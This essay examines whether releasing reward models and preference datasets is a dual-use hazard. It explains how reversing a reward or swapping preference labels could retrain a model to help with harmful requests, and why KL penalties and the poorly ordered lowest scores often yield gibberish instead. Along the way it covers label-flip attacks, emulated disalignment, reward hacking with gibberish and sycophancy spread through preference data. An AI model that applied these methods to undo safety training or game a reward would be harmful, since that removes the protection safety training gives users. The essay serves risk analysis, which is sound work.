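# Is releasing reward models and preference data a dual-use hazard?

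## Reward models, preference data and the case for worry

A reward model is a neural network that scores answers to questions. Developers train it to give higher scores to answers people like than to answers they dislike, using a preference dataset, which is a collection of comparisons in which a judge saw two answers to the same question and marked the better one. Developers use these tools to turn a raw language model, which only continues the text it is given, into an assistant that answers questions and declines to help with crimes. Companies and universities publish many reward models and preference datasets for anyone to download, and other researchers build on them. The same materials could in principle help someone train a model to behave badly, for instance by rewarding the answers that the judges rejected.

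### From one comparison to a trained model

Training starts with a model that has learned to predict the next word in a very large body of text. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) divides the usual next steps into three phases. Developers first fine-tune the model (train it further) on examples of good answers. They then collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they train the model with reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to repeat outputs that earned a high reward from the reward model.

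Suppose a user asks how to keep basil alive on a windowsill, and the model writes two answers. The first recommends six hours of sun a day, watering whenever the top of the soil feels dry, and pinching off the flower buds. The second explains that basil belongs to the mint family and that Italian cooks like it. A judge marks the first answer as better. The question, the two answers and the label form one preference pair.

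Labellers compare answers because people find grading harder. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version of the method, built at OpenAI. The researchers found that people struggled to grade texts consistently on an absolute scale, so they asked labellers to pick the best of four short texts. Even then, the researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time on two of the tasks, where random guessing would have produced 25%. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats preference labels as judgements that people make under instructions and time pressure, and warns that a labeller may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

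The reward model usually begins as a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. It might first give the sun-and-water answer 0.1 and the mint-family answer 0.3. That order contradicts the label, so training adjusts the parameters until the sun-and-water answer scores higher, perhaps 1.1 against −0.3. Under the statistical model that most developers use, a gap of 1.4 corresponds to a chance of about 80% that a judge would pick the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of zero to an even chance. Adding ten to both scores would change no prediction, because only the gap matters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this property for the general case and therefore describes a reward model as a proxy learned from comparisons, not a measuring instrument. After training on thousands of pairs, the reward model can score answers that no judge has read.

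Reinforcement learning depends on that ability. The language model receives the basil question again and writes a new answer, perhaps about drainage holes. The reward model scores it 0.9, and the training algorithm makes similar answers slightly more likely. Ziegler and colleagues ran two million such rounds for each model.

Unchecked, this process can exploit errors in the reward model. If the reward model has accidentally learned that good answers mention pinching, the language model may end up telling people to pinch things whatever they ask. Developers therefore subtract a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. The penalty grows as the model's outputs drift from those of the model it started from. This keeps the text coherent and close to the kinds of answer on which the reward model is reliable. Ziegler and colleagues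 found that when they let a model drift further, it received more reward but produced less natural text.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a developer can train the language model directly on the preference pairs, without generating new answers or scoring them. For the basil pair, DPO raises the probability of the sun-and-water answer relative to the mint-family answer, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. It adjusts more strongly when the model currently has the pair in the wrong order. Training still produces an implicit reward, because the change in each answer's probability works as a score. Anyone who has the model from before and after training can calculate that score, so a developer who publishes both versions has in effect published a reward too, even without releasing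 a reward model.

Since 2025 some developers have moved to reward models that write out their reasoning before scoring. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), from the chip company NVIDIA, describes one that receives a conversation and two candidate answers, reasons in text about the strengths and weaknesses of each, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks the pair. An earlier NVIDIA report, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), explains that these generative reward models handle unfamiliar material better and leave less room for reward hacking, in which a model finds answers that score well without being good.

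Language models have also taken over much of the judging. A judge model is a general-purpose language model that a developer asks to score another model's answers. Some datasets skip the comparison and label an answer as preferred because a stronger model wrote it. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, starts from the idea that a model learns from a pair mainly through the difference in quality between the two answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks down the data for one version. In 125,000 pairs, a strong model wrote the preferred answer and a much weaker one wrote the rejected answer. A GPT judge chose the winner in another 125,000, and 10,000 covered longer conversations. Training on these pairs more than doubled the rate at which the smaller Olmo 3 model agreed sycophantically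 with users. Preference data can evidently pass on habits that people reading the pairs would not notice.

### What developers publish

Preference training leaves a developer with a dataset, usually a reward model, and a trained language model, and the developer can publish any of these without the others. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. Most leading open-weight releases include neither the training data nor the training pipeline, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Published reward models and preference datasets are therefore fewer than published language models, but still numerous.

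The datasets Anthropic released in 2022 remain a common starting point. They contain human comparisons of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a separate collection of conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) took prompts from that second collection, had a language model answer them, and paid more than 70 workers to judge the results. The workers ranked the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, since a thorough answer to a criminal question can be both very helpful and very harmful. Most preference datasets combine the two judgements into one label, but BeaverTails keeps them separate, so users can train on either alone.

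More recent preference datasets rely on different kinds of judges. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes pairs that NVIDIA paid people to annotate. The pairs cover coding, science and several languages, and their licence permits commercial use. Arena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, has released its votes. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) uses more than 150,000 of them, along with a second set of labels that Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced for the same answers. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) still uses UltraFeedback, an older model-labelled set, as a standard of comparison, alongside the Olmo 3 pairs.

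Developers soon use published preference data to train and release reward models. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, selected 26 million with the help of human annotators and language models, and released eight reward models trained on them. They also found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench, the standard test for reward models, shared a base model or had very similar training data, so one good release can spread through most of the field. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) examined a pool of models in July 2026, and an earlier Skywork model with 8 billion parameters was one of the two most downloaded dedicated reward models in it.

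The largest releases now come from NVIDIA. With *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the company published a 120-billion-parameter language model and the generative reward model, almost twice as large, that was used to train it. The broader *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) release lets anyone download the model before and after post-training, the reward model, much of the training data, and the recipes.

| Release | What anyone can download | Size | Source |
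|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Preference dataset | 61,135 pairs | *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* |
| BeaverTails | Preference dataset with separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels | 361,903 pairs | Ji and colleagues |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Preference dataset with human labels | More than 40,000 samples | Wang and colleagues |
| Arena votes | Preference dataset from website visitors | 155,577 comparisons | *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* |
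| Olmo 3 pairs (Instruct version) | Preference dataset made largely by models | 259,922 pairs | *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Eight reward models | 0.6 to 8 billion parameters | Liu and colleagues |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Reward model, beside the language model | 235 billion parameters | *Nemotron 3 Super* |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Base model, trained model, reward model and data | 550 billion parameters for each model | *Nemotron 3 Ultra* |

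Developers publish reward models and preference data so that others can reuse them. Rafailov and colleagues remark that in practice developers would rather use an existing public dataset than generate answers and pay people to compare them, and NVIDIA trained its own generative reward models partly on HelpSteer3 and the Arena votes. But Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can open a closed model at any time and can never close an open one. The same is true of preference data once other people have copies.

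### Dual-use and marginal risk

Something is dual-use if people made it for a legitimate purpose and others could use it to cause serious harm. The standard cases come from the life sciences and chemistry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of the evidence by a large international group of experts, defines dual-use science through the example of research that could be used in medicine and also to develop biological or chemical weapons. The harm has to be serious because almost any tool can do some damage if misused, and a definition that included every such tool would give no reason to treat one release differently from another.

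Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their BeaverTails data could "theoretically be used to train AI assistants in a harmful or malicious manner", and they condemn such use. They published the data anyway, under a licence that forbids commercial use. The licence may deter companies, but it is unlikely to deter someone who already intends to break the law.

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do without it. Showing that a release could be misused does not establish how large that risk is. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) built a framework for judging open-weight models by their marginal risk. They argued that much of the disagreement about such models came from studies that examined different parts of the question under different assumptions. They also concluded that the research available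 at the time was not enough to determine the marginal risk for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

Suppose it costs $1,000 to produce a harmful model today, and a newly published reward model lowers that to $950. The marginal risk is the extra harm the $50 saving causes, through the few additional people who now try or the few additional attempts that now succeed. It does not include the harm the finished model could already do, because that model was available for $1,000. If the original cost were $1 million, a reward model that lowered it to $950 would add a great deal of marginal risk.

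Tse and colleagues apply the same standard, treating the added risk as minimal when an open model only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and easy to get elsewhere. But they caution that small increases in risk can accumulate over a series of releases into a large one, even when each looked acceptable by itself. This matters to anyone who judges releases one at a time, because the baseline for each new release includes what was published before it.

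### The four premises

The worry about reward models starts with how easily they can be reversed. Multiplying a reward by minus one makes training favour what it used to discourage. This is a reversed reward, and swapping the labels in a preference dataset is the equivalent. Swapping them on the basil pair would train an assistant to list plant families when someone asks about a dying basil plant. Swapping labels could do more harm with pairs from safety training, the part of training that makes a model decline harmful requests. In those pairs, the preferred answer refuses to help with, say, a fraud and the rejected answer provides the help, so swapping the labels would train the model to help.

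An argument for withholding reward models and preference data on these grounds needs four premises, which the sections below test in order.

1. The reward can be reversed. Training on a reversed reward, or on swapped labels, has to produce a working model that does what the original training discouraged.
2. The resulting model does harm that matters.
3. The release makes this appreciably cheaper than the alternatives.
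4. The harm that withholding would prevent exceeds what research would lose.

The technical premise seems somewhat plausible at first, because reward models usually score safe answers higher than unsafe ones. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested five well-regarded reward models on 1,183 pairs, each with a safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt, and the models scored the safe answer higher in 84% to 92% of cases. Reversing the sign of the scores would put the unsafe answer first just as often. But ranking existing answers is a different task from steering a language model to write new ones. A reward could be good at the first and still guide a model poorly towards competent harmful answers, since the lowest-scoring reply to a question may be gibberish.

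The worry concerns models that give capable help with things like fraud, cyberattacks or weapons, which is a more serious problem than an assistant that insults its users. A preference dataset mostly teaches a model to choose among answers it can already produce, so the capability has to come mainly from the model itself. The same reversed reward could therefore do trivial harm when applied to a small model and grave harm when applied to a very strong one.

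The marginal risk of a release depends on how much money, skill and time it saves someone who wants a harmful model, compared with the easiest other route. The main alternative is harmful fine-tuning, which is further training that removes a model's safety training or teaches it harmful behaviour directly. That person could also use a judge model to produce the scores that a reward model would have supplied, or download a model that somebody else has already altered.

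The last premise compares the harm that withholding would prevent with the work that researchers could no longer do or check, and nobody measures the two in the same units. Withholding may prevent less harm than the material could do, since copies of older datasets are widespread. A developer also has choices between full publication and none. One is managed access, which means release only to users whose identity and purpose someone has checked. Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners and later, after safety evaluations, to the public as downloadable weights. A case for restricting a release has to show that the restriction is better than these milder options as well as open publication.

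The argument fails for a given release if any one of its premises is false for that release. It can still succeed for another, because releases differ widely. A reward model with 0.6 billion parameters, a file of votes on coding answers and a dataset full of answers to criminal questions have little in common beyond their format. The first premise is also not always needed, since somebody could use preference data for harmful training without reversing anything, for example by training directly on the harmful answers that some datasets contain. Whether reversal works would then be irrelevant, but the questions about harm, cost and lost research would remain.

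## What reversing a reward does to a model

In theory, the first premise holds exactly, because the formula behind most reward models treats better and worse symmetrically. A dataset that specifies one goal therefore specifies the opposite goal just as precisely. Whether training towards that opposite goal produces a harmful model, or even one that writes readable text, depends on how far training lets the model move away from ordinary language and on how the reward model scores answers that nobody wants.

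### Swapping every label

Most developers fit reward models with the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. It gives every answer a score r and sets the probability that a judge prefers answer a to answer b at

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability, which is how the basil answers' gap of 1.4 became a chance of about 80%.

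The function is also symmetric, since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). Suppose someone swaps every label in a dataset. Answer a now wins whenever b originally won, which had probability σ(r(b) − r(a)). The scores −r(a) and −r(b) give the same probability, so −r fits the swapped dataset exactly as well as r fits the original, on every pair. With the basil scores reversed to −1.1 and 0.3, the model predicts an 80% chance that the mint-family answer wins. The predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so comparisons cannot determine the overall level of the scores for a question. Rafailov and colleagues proved that this level does not affect the language model that training aims for, so the swapped dataset defines a single goal, opposite to the original.

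The symmetry also applies to DPO. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyses a simplified language model in which each answer's score is a weighted sum of numerical features. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a pair only changes the sign of the difference between their features, so swapping every pair would move the model's parameters equally far from their starting point in exactly the opposite direction. The symmetry is only approximate for real language models, which are more complex.

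An experiment in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) shows how approximate the reversal is. Puri and Prakash took two Skywork reward models with 8 billion parameters, one built on Meta's Llama and one on Alibaba's Qwen, and trained them further on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice in which the harmful answer was labeled "preferred". Before this training, both models scored sound advice above harmful advice in all 799 test pairs. Afterwards, they scored the harmful advice higher in 88% to 98% of the pairs, including pairs about law, sport and home repairs, which the training data didn't cover.

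Retraining reversed the order of the scores but shrank the gap between them. In the Llama-based model, sound advice had led harmful advice by 37 points on average, and after retraining harmful advice led by only about 3. A control run on harmless pairs, which taught the model to score polite answers higher, also shrank the gap to 3 points but didn't reverse it, so most of the shrinkage came from the retraining and not from the harmful content. The reversal also didn't extend to harmful content in general. On the safety questions in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), where a reward model has to score one right answer above three wrong ones, the altered models still succeeded 82% to 90% of the time. Puri and Prakash were retraining a model that others had already trained in the opposite direction on millions of pairs. Multiplying the model's output by minus one is a cleaner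 way to reverse the order, since it preserves the size of every gap.

Changing what a language model writes proved harder than changing how a reward model scores. Puri and Prakash also used the same pairs to train the two language models from which they had built the reward models. After training with DPO, the Llama model gave the harmful answer a higher probability per word fragment in 67% to 71% of test pairs, up from 25%. The Qwen model's share rose only from 23% to about 30%. The DPO-trained models gave no clearly misaligned answer in 800 attempts at open-ended questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. Those questions were not about medicine or finance, so the result does not show what advice the models would have given in those fields. Puri and Prakash also did not train a language model against one of their altered reward models, which is the step the first premise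 depends on.

### What the KL penalty does

For that step, the mathematics gives a definite prediction. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the model π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is a question, y is an answer that π writes to it, π_ref is the frozen starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL term is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the answers that π writes. It is zero when the two models behave identically.

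Collecting the terms shows that the whole expression equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and one particular distribution. A KL divergence is never negative, so the best possible π is that distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to one. Reversing the reward changes r to −r in the exponent and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged.

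Under this formula, training only reweights answers the starting model could already give, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward. The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. The same β can therefore keep the trained model close to the starting model with one reward model and let it move much further away with another. The two Skywork models differ in scale, with an average gap between sound and harmful advice of 37 points in one and 21 in the other.

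### A worked example

Suppose the model can reply to a request for help with a crime in only four ways. It refuses half the time, gives a vague answer 40% of the time, gives real help 10% of the time, and produces gibberish once in a million replies. The reward model scores these replies 2, 0, −2 and −6, respectively. The formula then gives the following shares.

| Reply | Starting share | Reward | Normal, β = 1 | Reversed, β = 1 | Reversed, β = 0.5 | Reversed, β = 0.25 |
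|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 50% | 2 | 90% | 6% | 0.2% | almost 0 |
| Vague answer | 40% | 0 | 10% | 33% | 7% | almost 0 |
| Harmful answer | 10% | −2 | 0.3% | 61% | 91% | 1% |
| Gibberish | 0.0001% | −6 | almost 0 | 0.03% | 3% | 99% |

At β = 1, reversing the reward multiplies the harmful answer's 0.1 by e^2, which gives 0.74. The vague answer stays at 0.4, and the refusal falls from 0.5 to 0.07. These add up to about 1.21, so the harmful answer's share rises from 10% to 61%.

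As the penalty weakens, the model first becomes more harmful and then becomes useless. Gibberish starts out 100,000 times less likely than the harmful answer, but the reversed reward scores it 4 points higher. At β = 1, those 4 points multiply gibberish's relative odds by e^4, or about 55, which is far too little to close the gap. At β = 0.25, they multiply the odds by e^16, or almost 9 million, making gibberish 89 times as likely as the harmful answer. The two are equally likely at a β of about 0.35.

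Training on the original reward with the same weak penalty (β = 0.25) would have been fine here. The model refuses in more than 99.9% of replies, because the highest-scoring reply was already the most common before training. Reversing the reward loses this advantage, because the lowest-scoring replies are bad in many different ways and a language model almost never writes them.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the term over-optimisation for training in which the reward model's score keeps improving while the actual quality eventually gets worse. This is a familiar problem with ordinary rewards. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to write cheerful text without the KL penalty, it produced strings such as "instantly easily easily easily". With a reversed reward, over-optimisation makes the model worse at producing harmful text. The same researchers,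 who once flipped a sign by accident, remarked that flipping a reward would usually produce incoherent text.

A similar rise and fall appears when nobody trains the model at all and a user simply generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) works out the case in which the scores of correct and incorrect answers both follow bell curves. If correct answers score higher on average but the scores of incorrect answers vary more, picking from a larger n helps at first and then hurts, because the luckiest incorrect answer eventually overtakes the best correct one. The crossover comes at roughly

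n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where μ and σ are the averages and spreads of the two groups. With averages 3 points apart and spreads that differ by 1, n* is about 90. For a reversed reward, competent harmful answers would take the place of the correct ones and gibberish the place of the incorrect ones, and the same crossover would follow if the scores of gibberish vary more.

The formula for π* describes where training would end if it ran perfectly. An actual run learns only from answers the model happens to write, and it could spend a long time on harmful answers before finding a one-in-a-million reply. Ziegler and colleagues compared their models with the theoretical optimum and found a significant gap after two million rounds, though more training largely closed it. But a real model can also move from fluent prose to gibberish a word at a time, with each small loss of sense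 earning slightly more reversed reward. The exact shares in the table are therefore not a forecast. The more reliable result is that reversal yields coherent harm only while the KL penalty holds the model near normal language and the reward ranks bad answers sensibly.

### How reliable the lowest scores are

The second of those conditions looks doubtful, because hardly anything in the making of a reward model depends on the order of its lowest scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, proved a result that explains why. They assumed that the true quality of answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that a faulty reward model hands out the same range of scores but attaches some of them to the wrong answers. The average true quality after training is then

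∫ q(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1)), taken from u = 0 to u = 1,

where q(u) is the true quality of the answer that received score u. The exponential makes mistakes at the top far more expensive than mistakes at the bottom. At β = 0.25, an answer with a score of 1 carries about 55 times the weight of an answer with a score of 0. In their calculations, a reward model that ranked only the best 10% of answers correctly and misgraded the rest still trained a model to nearly the best possible result, once training had moved it a moderate distance from its start.

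Reversing the reward makes the accuracy of the lowest scores matter most, instead of the highest. The reward model then has to distinguish terrible answers from merely bad ones, which its developer had little reason to care about. A reward model could do its intended job almost perfectly while ranking the worst answers in no meaningful order, and it would then be a very poor guide when reversed.

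The usual tests would not reveal the disorder. In the safety questions that Malik and colleagues wrote, one answer declines a request and three comply with it. A reward model gets a question right if it scores the refusal highest, regardless of how it orders the other three. The best model in their comparison, the Llama-based Skywork model, got 96.7% of these questions right. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tested whether reward models' stated confidence matches how often they are right, but also only for the top choice among four answers.

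*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct look at what reward models score lowest. Christian and colleagues had ten open reward models score every possible one-token reply (a token is a word or a fragment of one) to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 128,000 such replies for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma. The highest-scoring replies were unsurprising words like "love", "freedom" and "wonder", but the lowest-scoring ones depended heavily on the model. One model with 2 billion parameters gave its lowest scores to slurs and to words for violence and murder. Another from the same developer, with 3 billion, gave most of its lowest scores to scraps of broken computer code. Christian and colleagues think the first list reflects training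 for harmlessness and the second training for helpfulness. Reversing the first reward would push a model towards abuse and reversing the second would push it towards nonsense, and neither list has much to do with competent help for a criminal.

Most of the replies got low scores and a few scored much higher, so the models separated good replies more finely than bad ones. Christian and colleagues compared the scores with 1.8 million choices that people had made on a public website between pairs of things, people and ideas. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, agreement between the models and people was 0.19 for the 100 items that people ranked highest and 0.08 for the 100 they ranked lowest. People ranked the Holocaust last, and most of the models placed it substantially higher. The website's users are not a representative sample, and even 0.19 is weak agreement,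 but the weaker agreement on the lowest-ranked items fits the theory's prediction.

The researchers suggest that the wording of the labelling task may contribute. Developers ask people which answer is better and seldom which is worse. Psychologists have found that people attend more to good features when asked the first question and more to bad features when asked the second. When the researchers changed the prompt to ask for the worst thing ever, the scores did not simply reverse, and many replies scored badly on both questions. Reversing a reward for "best" therefore does not produce a reward for "worst", even though the two look alike in the algebra of the labels.

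One-word replies are easy to list but unlike anything a chatbot writes, so Christian and colleagues also searched for longer replies with very low scores. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the worst single words scored about −9.6, while the worst longer strings reached −16 and −17. The single words were violent, but the longer strings were meaningless jumbles of code fragments and symbols, as in the worked example.

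That ordering does not hold for every reward model, though. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) measured how the two Skywork models score meaningless text. Measurements in Puri and Prakash imply that the fluent harmful advice they tested averaged about −3 on the Qwen-based model and −7 on the Llama-based one. Random tokens averaged −7.9 on the Qwen-based model, so reversal would favour them over the harmful advice. On the Llama-based model, random tokens averaged −3.4, above the harmful advice, but scrambled text averaged −18, far below it. These comparisons are rough because the two studies used different questions, and because a model that drifts away from language is more likely to repeat itself than to emit random tokens. They do suggest that whether reversal favours harmful advice or nonsense can depend on which kind of nonsense the model produces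 first.

Meaningless text can also score very high. Zhang, Huo and colleagues searched for high-scoring gibberish and found examples that averaged 34 to 44 on the Llama-based model, while answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 17. That model's scores for nonsense thus range from −18 to 44, and with a spread like that, selecting heavily for either high or low reward fails.

Someone who reversed a downloaded reward model could not easily predict the outcome from its training data either. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traced differences in reward models' scores to the language models they were built on. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and quantity of the preference data.

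This unreliability matters most when the KL penalty is weak. When a stronger penalty keeps the model close to normal language, a reversed reward only has to score compliance above refusal, and reward models are good at distinguishing the two. It is much less likely to give the most capable harmful answer the highest score. Most preference labels also reward helpfulness, so accuracy and useful detail normally raise an answer's score. Reversing the score would penalise them, and among replies that comply with a criminal request, training would tend to favour wrong or useless ones.

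## Accidents and experiments with reversed rewards

In 2019 a programming error at OpenAI reversed a reward, and the language model trained on it wrote fluent obscenity instead of gibberish. Since then a drug company has reversed a score on purpose, and researchers have trained language models on a public preference dataset with the preferences reversed, or to produce text that a classifier rates as harmful. All of these cases bear on the first premise, but the rewards differed widely, and few of the people involved measured whether the results would help a criminal.

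### The 2019 bug

Ziegler and colleagues were training a 774-million-parameter language model to continue passages from books in a happy tone. Labellers picked the happiest of four continuations. The researchers told them to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative and not to choose it, even if it was cheerful.

A reorganisation of the code introduced a bug that reversed both the reward and the sign of the KL penalty. The researchers report that the model learned to write negative text while still being pulled towards natural language. This is surprising because a reversed KL penalty, on its own, would reward the model for drifting away from ordinary text, so the combination seems likely to produce gibberish. The researchers don't give the faulty code, so it is unclear how the two changes combined.

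The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers thought the bug remarkable because it produced "maximally bad output". They were asleep while the model trained and discovered the problem only when the run had finished. Afterwards they suggested letting any labeller stop a training run that had gone wrong, just as a worker in Toyota's factories can pull a cord to stop the production line.

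With the reward for happy text reversed, the model wrote obscenity rather than sad text because the labellers had been instructed to treat obscenity as worse than sadness. The labellers only picked the best text in each comparison, so explicit text must have received its very low score by losing comparisons.

The suggestion about the cord implies that people were still labelling during the faulty run. In the version of the method with ongoing labelling, the team kept collecting comparisons of the model's latest outputs and retrained the reward model 19 times. If the faulty run worked like this, labellers spent part of the night rejecting explicit text, at least while some of the four continuations were clean. Each rejection would have made the reward model better at recognising explicit text, and so given the reversed training a more accurate target. That may be why the lowest scores were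 reliable enough to guide the training, even though reward models usually rank their worst answers poorly. Someone who downloads a finished reward model gets no such corrections unless they pay for new labels.

The account is one paragraph long and includes no measurements or samples from the faulty model. It does show that a reversed reward can produce fluent text of exactly the kind the labellers were trying to prevent. But explicit text is easy to recognise and write, even for a small model, while working instructions for a crime are not. Nothing this model wrote would have helped anyone commit a crime.

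### A drug-design system that proposed poisons

In 2020, the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small North Carolina company that looks for treatments for rare and infectious diseases, to speak about how someone could misuse drug-discovery AI. Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist at the company, told Chemistry World that the question at first baffled him and his colleagues because the purpose of their work was to make medicines. Within five minutes of discussing it, they realised they could simply reverse part of the score.

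The company's software, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules and scores them. Normally a molecule gains points for a predicted medical effect and loses them for predicted toxicity. The team made the software reward toxicity instead and left it running overnight. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, MegaSyn proposed 40,000 molecules in less than six hours on a 2015 computer. They included the nerve agent VX, whose exact structure nobody had entered, and other known chemical weapons. Many of the rest were new, and the software predicted that a good number of them would be more toxic than VX.

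Nobody made or tested any of these molecules, or checked whether they could be made. The claim that some were more toxic than VX rests entirely on predictions, and a search that keeps the highest predictions will also keep the predictor's worst overestimates. Urbina accepted that the list contained false positives, though he thought there was a real possibility that something in it was more potent than VX. The known weapons are better evidence because their toxicity doesn't depend on the software, and they showed that the reversed score had led the search to toxic compounds. The experiment established how easily someone can redirect such a system, but not how toxic the new molecules are. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of drug-design methods, makes the same distinction.

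The results made Urbina and the company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, uncomfortable. They decided not to narrow down the list, even on a computer, or to test anything on it. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist who was not involved in the work, told Scientific American that they were right to stop once they had demonstrated the threat. The team later briefed the White House's science office and published a commentary in a scientific journal. They withheld the details of their approach from readers, although the journal's reviewers had access to them.

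By withholding the details, the team kept the molecules and the particular models out of circulation, but it had to state the idea of reversing the score in order to warn anyone about it. In *A different shade of grey*, a reply written that April, Chris von Csefalvay (2022) argued that the idea had never been a secret, because almost anyone who had worked in computational drug design already knew that a score used to steer away from toxicity can also be used to steer towards it. Shahar Avin, a risk researcher at Cambridge, was more surprised by the profession's shock than by the result. He told Chemistry World that trying the reversal should have been a natural "red team" exercise, a deliberate search for ways to misuse one's own work.

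The critics mostly accepted that the reversal had worked and doubted that it mattered. Von Csefalvay pointed out that no model could reliably judge whether a molecule could be made at an acceptable cost. A weapon also needs properties besides toxicity, and he saw little reason for anyone to want a new one, since existing weapons are lethal enough. Jeffrey Kovac, a chemist who writes about scientific ethics, likewise doubted that more toxic compounds would make a qualitative difference. Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* lists stability, raw materials, manufacturing and regulation among the obstacles between a predicted molecule and a usable product, and suggests that they partly explain why AI hasn't yet produced miracle drugs.

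Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, thought regulation could be premature because past programmes had repeatedly found that things that seemed possible in theory failed in practice. Elana Fertig, of Johns Hopkins University, thought that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the development of a weapon. The two views are compatible, since faster design helps only a group that can carry out all the later steps, and such a group might have managed the design anyway.

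If reversing the score is so easy, controlling the company's data might be a better safeguard. Campbell, Herington and White (2026), in *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, tested whether removing the most sensitive part of a dataset would stop a model from learning about it. They used harmless stand-ins for toxicity, such as how readily a molecule dissolves in fat. Removing the molecules with the highest values didn't work, because the models extrapolated from the ones that remained. Adding random errors to the sensitive part of the data made predictions there less accurate. Campbell and colleagues hoped to hinder individuals and small groups, since a state might be able to rebuild the data.

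These experiments did not test language models. But if reward models extrapolate in the same way, removing the most harmful answers from a preference dataset might not stop a reward model from detecting similar ones. Corrupting the labels on those answers could work better, but it would also make the dataset less useful for its intended purpose.

### Training in both directions

*Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory that trained the same model on the same data in both directions, a comparison missing from both the bug and MegaSyn cases. The researchers trained some copies of a language model towards the preferences in Anthropic's 2022 data and others against them, at seven strengths in each direction, the greatest 64 times the least. They trained with DPO and used a reward model only at the end, to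 score the safety of each copy's answers to questions.

Training towards the preferences made the model safer, increasingly so at higher strengths, while training against them made it more harmful. The researchers then compared the copies trained against the preferences with a shortcut that needs no training. The shortcut reverses the implicit reward, using the outputs of two existing models, one from before safety training and one from after, to imitate the result of reversed training.

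At low and moderate strengths, the shortcut produced more harmful answers than the actual training did, which surprised the researchers. The safer the safety-trained model was, the more harmful the shortcut's answers were. A developer who trained a model more thoroughly for safety and published it with the original would therefore let others use the shortcut to produce more harmful answers.

The pattern did not hold at the greatest strengths, where the shortcut fell far behind real reversed training. Its answers became too short to contain much harm, rather than garbled as in the worked example. Zhou and colleagues suspect that a very harmful answer has to be adjusted as a whole, which the shortcut can't do because it works one token at a time.

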